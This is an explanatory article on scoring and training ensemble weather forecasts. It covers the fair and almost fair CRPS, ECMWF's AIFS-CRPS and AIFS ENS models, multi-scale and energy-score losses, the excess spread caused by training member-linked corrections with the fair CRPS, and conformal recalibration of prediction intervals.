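When an ensemble has few members, the standard CRPS estimate rewards spread too little. Ferro calculated that a two-member ensemble scores best when its spread is only 38% of the correct spread.

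The fair CRPS removes this bias but has a gap. Suppose all members but one equal the outcome, and the last is wrong by d. It is then also a distance |d| from each of the other m − 1 members, so

fair CRPS = |d|/m − 2(m − 1)|d|/(2m(m − 1)) = 0.

The score is zero whether the last member is wrong by 1 °C or by 100 °C. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, point out that this is more likely to happen in training because networks commonly use low-precision numbers, which make exact matches more frequent. They propose the *almost fair CRPS*:

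almost fair CRPS = α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × standard CRPS, with α = 0.95.

In the case above, this equals (1 − α)|d|/m². With two members and an error of 20 °C, the score is 0.25 °C instead of zero, so training now favours a smaller error.

The almost fair score gives the standard score a 5% weight, which brings back a little of the standard score's bias. For normal distributions, the spread that optimizes the almost fair score is 95% of the correct spread with two ensemble members and 98% with four.

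### AIFS-CRPS

Lang and colleagues used this score to train AIFS-CRPS, a weather model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network forecasts six hours ahead and receives different random noise for each ensemble member. Training began with single steps and gradually extended to 72 hours, with each step starting from the network's previous output. It used four members per training case at a resolution of about 1°, but only two at 0.25° to save computing time.

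In 50-member forecasts from February to September 2024, AIFS-CRPS had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physical ensemble for most upper-air variables, by about 5% to 20%, but it was often worse high in the atmosphere. The finer version was also better for most surface variables, although its advantage for precipitation lasted only about eight days. Generating one 15-day member took about four minutes on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

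Speed is a major advantage of training against the CRPS, because each forecast step needs only one network evaluation. Kossaifi and colleagues trained similar networks in different ways and timed them on the same type of processor. A six-hour step took 3.3 seconds with the CRPS-trained network and 88 seconds with a diffusion model.

Outside the tropics, AIFS-CRPS had too much spread for several variables. The almost fair CRPS is unlikely to be the cause, since it slightly favours too little spread. A more likely cause is that all members start from the same estimate of the atmosphere in training but from different estimates in use. Because the training members share an estimate, the network may learn to represent errors in it through its noise, and starting from different estimates may then count some of the uncertainty twice. ECMWF had also tuned the differences between those estimates for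 its physical model, which makes larger errors. In first tests, changing the size of these differences improved calibration.

ECMWF (2025) began running the model operationally on 1 July 2025 as AIFS ENS, with 51 members. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson report that it improves on the physical ensemble by up to 25% but still has too much spread for a range of upper-air variables.

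On 4 December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced a new version for experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The model matches the physical ensemble's probabilistic skill in weeks two to six and has smaller biases. It is trained on the fair CRPS with four members, according to *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026). Training with four members doesn't limit the ensemble's size in use, and *AIFS-SUBS* suggests that real-time ensembles could have about 1,000 members.

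### Errors in spatial structure

AIFS-CRPS training scores each location separately and averages the results, so the score doesn't depend on whether the forecast values at neighbouring locations are consistent with each other. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) illustrates this with sine waves that start at random points in their cycle. At any one location, long and short waves have the same distribution of values. The average fair CRPS was therefore the same whatever the wavelength of the forecast, in a simulation with eight forecast waves per case and 4,000 repetitions.

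The proposed solution, a *multi-scale loss*, scores a smoothed version of each map and separately scores the detail that the smoothing removed. In the simulation, a version with three scales gave the best score to the correct wavelength.

The researchers then trained AIFS-CRPS with a two-scale version and made eight-member forecasts for every day of 2019. The CRPS was almost identical to that of the original, but the maps were more realistic. The original produced too much small-scale variation, visible as wiggly contour lines. The new version reduced this, though some error remained at the smallest scales.

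ECMWF (2026) adopted the multi-scale loss in the second version of AIFS ENS, which became operational on 12 May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, report fewer artefacts and better structure across scales. The upgrade also changed the network's connections and prevented impossible values such as negative rainfall, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement.

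The energy score is a possible alternative, since only the true joint distribution has the best expected energy score. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, July 2026) compared 1° models trained with the almost fair CRPS, with a fair energy score for the whole globe, or with fair energy scores for small neighbourhoods plus a weak global one. Outside the tropics, all three had about the same skill. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version did best and the global energy score did somewhat worse than the CRPS.

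The researchers also trained smaller models with 12 different losses and compared how much their forecasts varied at each spatial scale. Neither the ordinary CRPS nor the global energy score constrained small-scale variation well. All the losses that scored different scales separately or compared neighbouring locations gave more realistic maps. The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. For example, a loss that breaks each map into waves and scores their sizes or positions worked about as well as the multi-scale losses only after they adjusted the weights. The researchers caution that larger models or longer training might reduce these differences.

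Pointwise training can also produce too little fine detail. Kossaifi and colleagues describe this as the usual fault of CRPS-trained models, whereas the original AIFS-CRPS had too much. Both faults are possible because a pointwise score doesn't constrain how values vary together. To prevent them, they added a CRPS for the sizes of the waves to their loss. They report that this also stabilized training with two members, without the almost fair correction, although the ensemble still had too little spread.

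### When a correction links the members

The fair CRPS assumes that members are independent draws, but some corrections use the whole ensemble to adjust each member. Roberts shows that training such a correction with the fair CRPS can produce far too much spread. The simplest example is a linear correction:

corrected member = a + b × (ensemble mean) + c × (member − ensemble mean).

Suppose the outcome and each of an ensemble's five members are the sum of the same predictable part, with a variance of 1, and their own independent noise, also with a variance of 1. This ensemble is already reliable, but minimizing the expected fair CRPS gives a = 0, b = 0.833 and c = 1.559, so the correction inflates the members' deviations from their mean by 56%.

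The value of b is reasonable. The average of five members still contains some noise, and shrinking it towards the long-run average reduces the variance of its error from 1.2 to 1.167. The problem is c. The difference between two corrected members has a variance of 2c², but the difference between a corrected member and the outcome has a variance of 1.167 + 0.8c². The factor is 0.8 instead of 1 because one-fifth of each member's noise is already in the ensemble mean, so subtracting the mean removes part of it. The expected fair CRPS is

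√(2/π) × √(1.167 + 0.8c²) − c/√π,

which is lowest at c = 1.559. With a factor of 1, the minimum would be at c = 1.08, which is the correct standard deviation given the remaining error in the mean. Inflating the deviations therefore earns the full reward for spread but only part of the penalty.

The correction lowers the expected fair CRPS from 0.564 to 0.528. This can't be a real improvement, because even a forecaster who knew the predictable part exactly would score 0.564. The same correction would worsen the expected CRPS of a very large ensemble by 7%, to 0.604.

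Fitting a normal distribution by its exact CRPS avoids this problem. With the same five members, the fit gives a mean of 0.833 times the ensemble mean and a variance of 1.167. This is the correct distribution given the available information, and its expected CRPS is 0.609. The fit still depends on ensemble size, but applying the five-member fit to a very large ensemble would make the CRPS only about 1.5% worse than with no correction.

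The table shows how the linear correction affects reliable ensembles of different sizes. The spread-error ratio should be 1, and so should the total variance ratio, which is the variance of the members over all forecasts divided by the variance of the outcomes. The row for five members comes from Roberts's formulas.

| Members | Multiplier c, fair CRPS | Spread-error ratio, fair CRPS | Total variance ratio, fair CRPS | Total variance ratio, standard CRPS |
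|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.37 | 2.45 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

With two members, the fair score keeps improving as c grows, so there is no best c. Correcting against the standard CRPS gives a spread-error ratio of 1 at every ensemble size, but the corrected forecasts vary too little from case to case. Both errors in the total variance grow when the predictable part is small, as it is in forecasts several weeks ahead.

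### Transformers trained with three or nine members

Roberts found the same problem in a neural network called the *ensemble transformer*, which corrects each member using a weighted combination of all the members' deviations from their mean. Roberts trained it with the fair CRPS to correct ECMWF forecasts of weekly average temperature up to six weeks ahead. The training data covered 1959 to 2017, with nine members per forecast. A second version used three members, chosen at random for each round of training.

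Roberts compared it with a new design, the *trajectory transformer*, which processes each member separately but combines information from all six weeks of that member's path. The members therefore stay independent, as the fair CRPS requires. The table shows the spread-error ratios on forecasts from 2021 to 2023, along with those the linear formula predicts.

| Correction | Three training members | Nine training members |
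|---|---|---|
| Ensemble transformer | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Prediction of the linear formula | 2.45 | 1.27 |
| Trajectory transformer | About 1 | About 1 |

The linear formula comes close to the ensemble transformer's results, which supports Roberts's explanation. With three training members, the ensemble transformer had a much better fair CRPS than the other networks, even though its spread and error were about ten times those of the uncorrected forecasts.

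Roberts then applied the nine-member versions to ensembles of nine and 100 members from 2018 to 2023. The comparison used departures from each forecast system's usual temperatures to remove average biases. The ensemble transformer seemed to improve the nine-member forecasts significantly in weeks two to six, but it seemed to make the 100-member forecasts worse. The 100-member test had only 24 start dates, against 288 for the nine-member test, but the direction of the change agrees with the linear example.

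The trajectory transformer gave similar results with 9 and 100 members. Most of its benefit came from correcting average biases, and once Roberts removed the effect of those biases, it made the first week's forecasts slightly worse. It also can't use the ensemble's current spread when correcting a member. Roberts presents it as a proof of concept rather than a method ready for operational use.

To keep a correction that links members, a developer could instead choose parameters that make the spread-error ratio and the total variance ratio both equal 1. Large training ensembles also help in the linear case, because the dependence between members disappears as the ensemble size m grows, but not when members remain dependent at any size.

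### Recalibrating finished forecasts

Users can also correct finished prediction intervals by *conformal adjustment*, which uses past errors and doesn't minimize a sample score. Suppose a user has 99 past forecasts with 90% intervals. For each one, the user measures how far the outcome was outside the interval or, if it was inside, takes its distance to the nearer end as a negative number. The user then moves both ends of the next interval outwards by the 90th smallest of the 99 distances. If that distance is 0.4 °C, an interval from 14.7 to 21.3 °C becomes 14.3 to 21.7 °C.

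If the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the rank argument for sorted samples also applies to these distances. The adjusted interval therefore contains the outcome at least 90% of the time, whatever the shape of the forecast distribution. This coverage is an average over all cases, so the intervals may still be too narrow in winter and too wide in summer. The guarantee also weakens if the climate or the forecasting model changes.

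Conformal adjustment also widens intervals that are too narrow only because they come from a small sample, such as 20 paths. But if the user switches to 1,000 paths and keeps the same adjustment, the intervals will be too wide.

Adjusting the interval at each step doesn't change the sample paths, so the intervals and paths no longer agree. To recalibrate the paths as well, the user can replace each path's value at each step with the value at the same quantile level of the corrected distribution. This keeps the paths in the same order at each step, as ensemble copula coupling does.

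| Correction | Effect on dependence within paths |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution for each step | Loses it, so the user has to add a copula or reorder samples |
| Linear correction of each member, with positive c | Keeps the members' order and correlations within each forecast |
| Moving members to corrected quantiles | Keeps the members' order, but correlations can change |
| Conformal adjustment of separate intervals | Leaves the paths unchanged and doesn't describe dependence |
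| Ensemble transformer | Can change it, because the network corrects each week separately |
| Trajectory transformer | Can change it using the whole path, but the training score doesn't check the result |

The last row follows from how Roberts trained the network. The loss adds up the fair CRPS for each week, so it doesn't directly reward the correct dependence between weeks.

Keeping the original dependence helps only if it was right. In the earlier example of 24 hourly temperatures, the correct standard deviation is 2 °C for each hour and 1.42 °C for the daily average. Suppose a model has the right correlations but an hourly standard deviation of only 1.5 °C. Multiplying every deviation by 4/3 corrects both standard deviations. If the model instead draws each hour independently, the same correction fixes the hourly standard deviation but raises that of the daily average only from 0.31 to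 0.41 °C.

The user could apply conformal adjustment directly to the interval for the daily average, which would give it the right coverage even with independent draws. But intervals for other quantities, such as the day's highest temperature, would each need their own adjustment.
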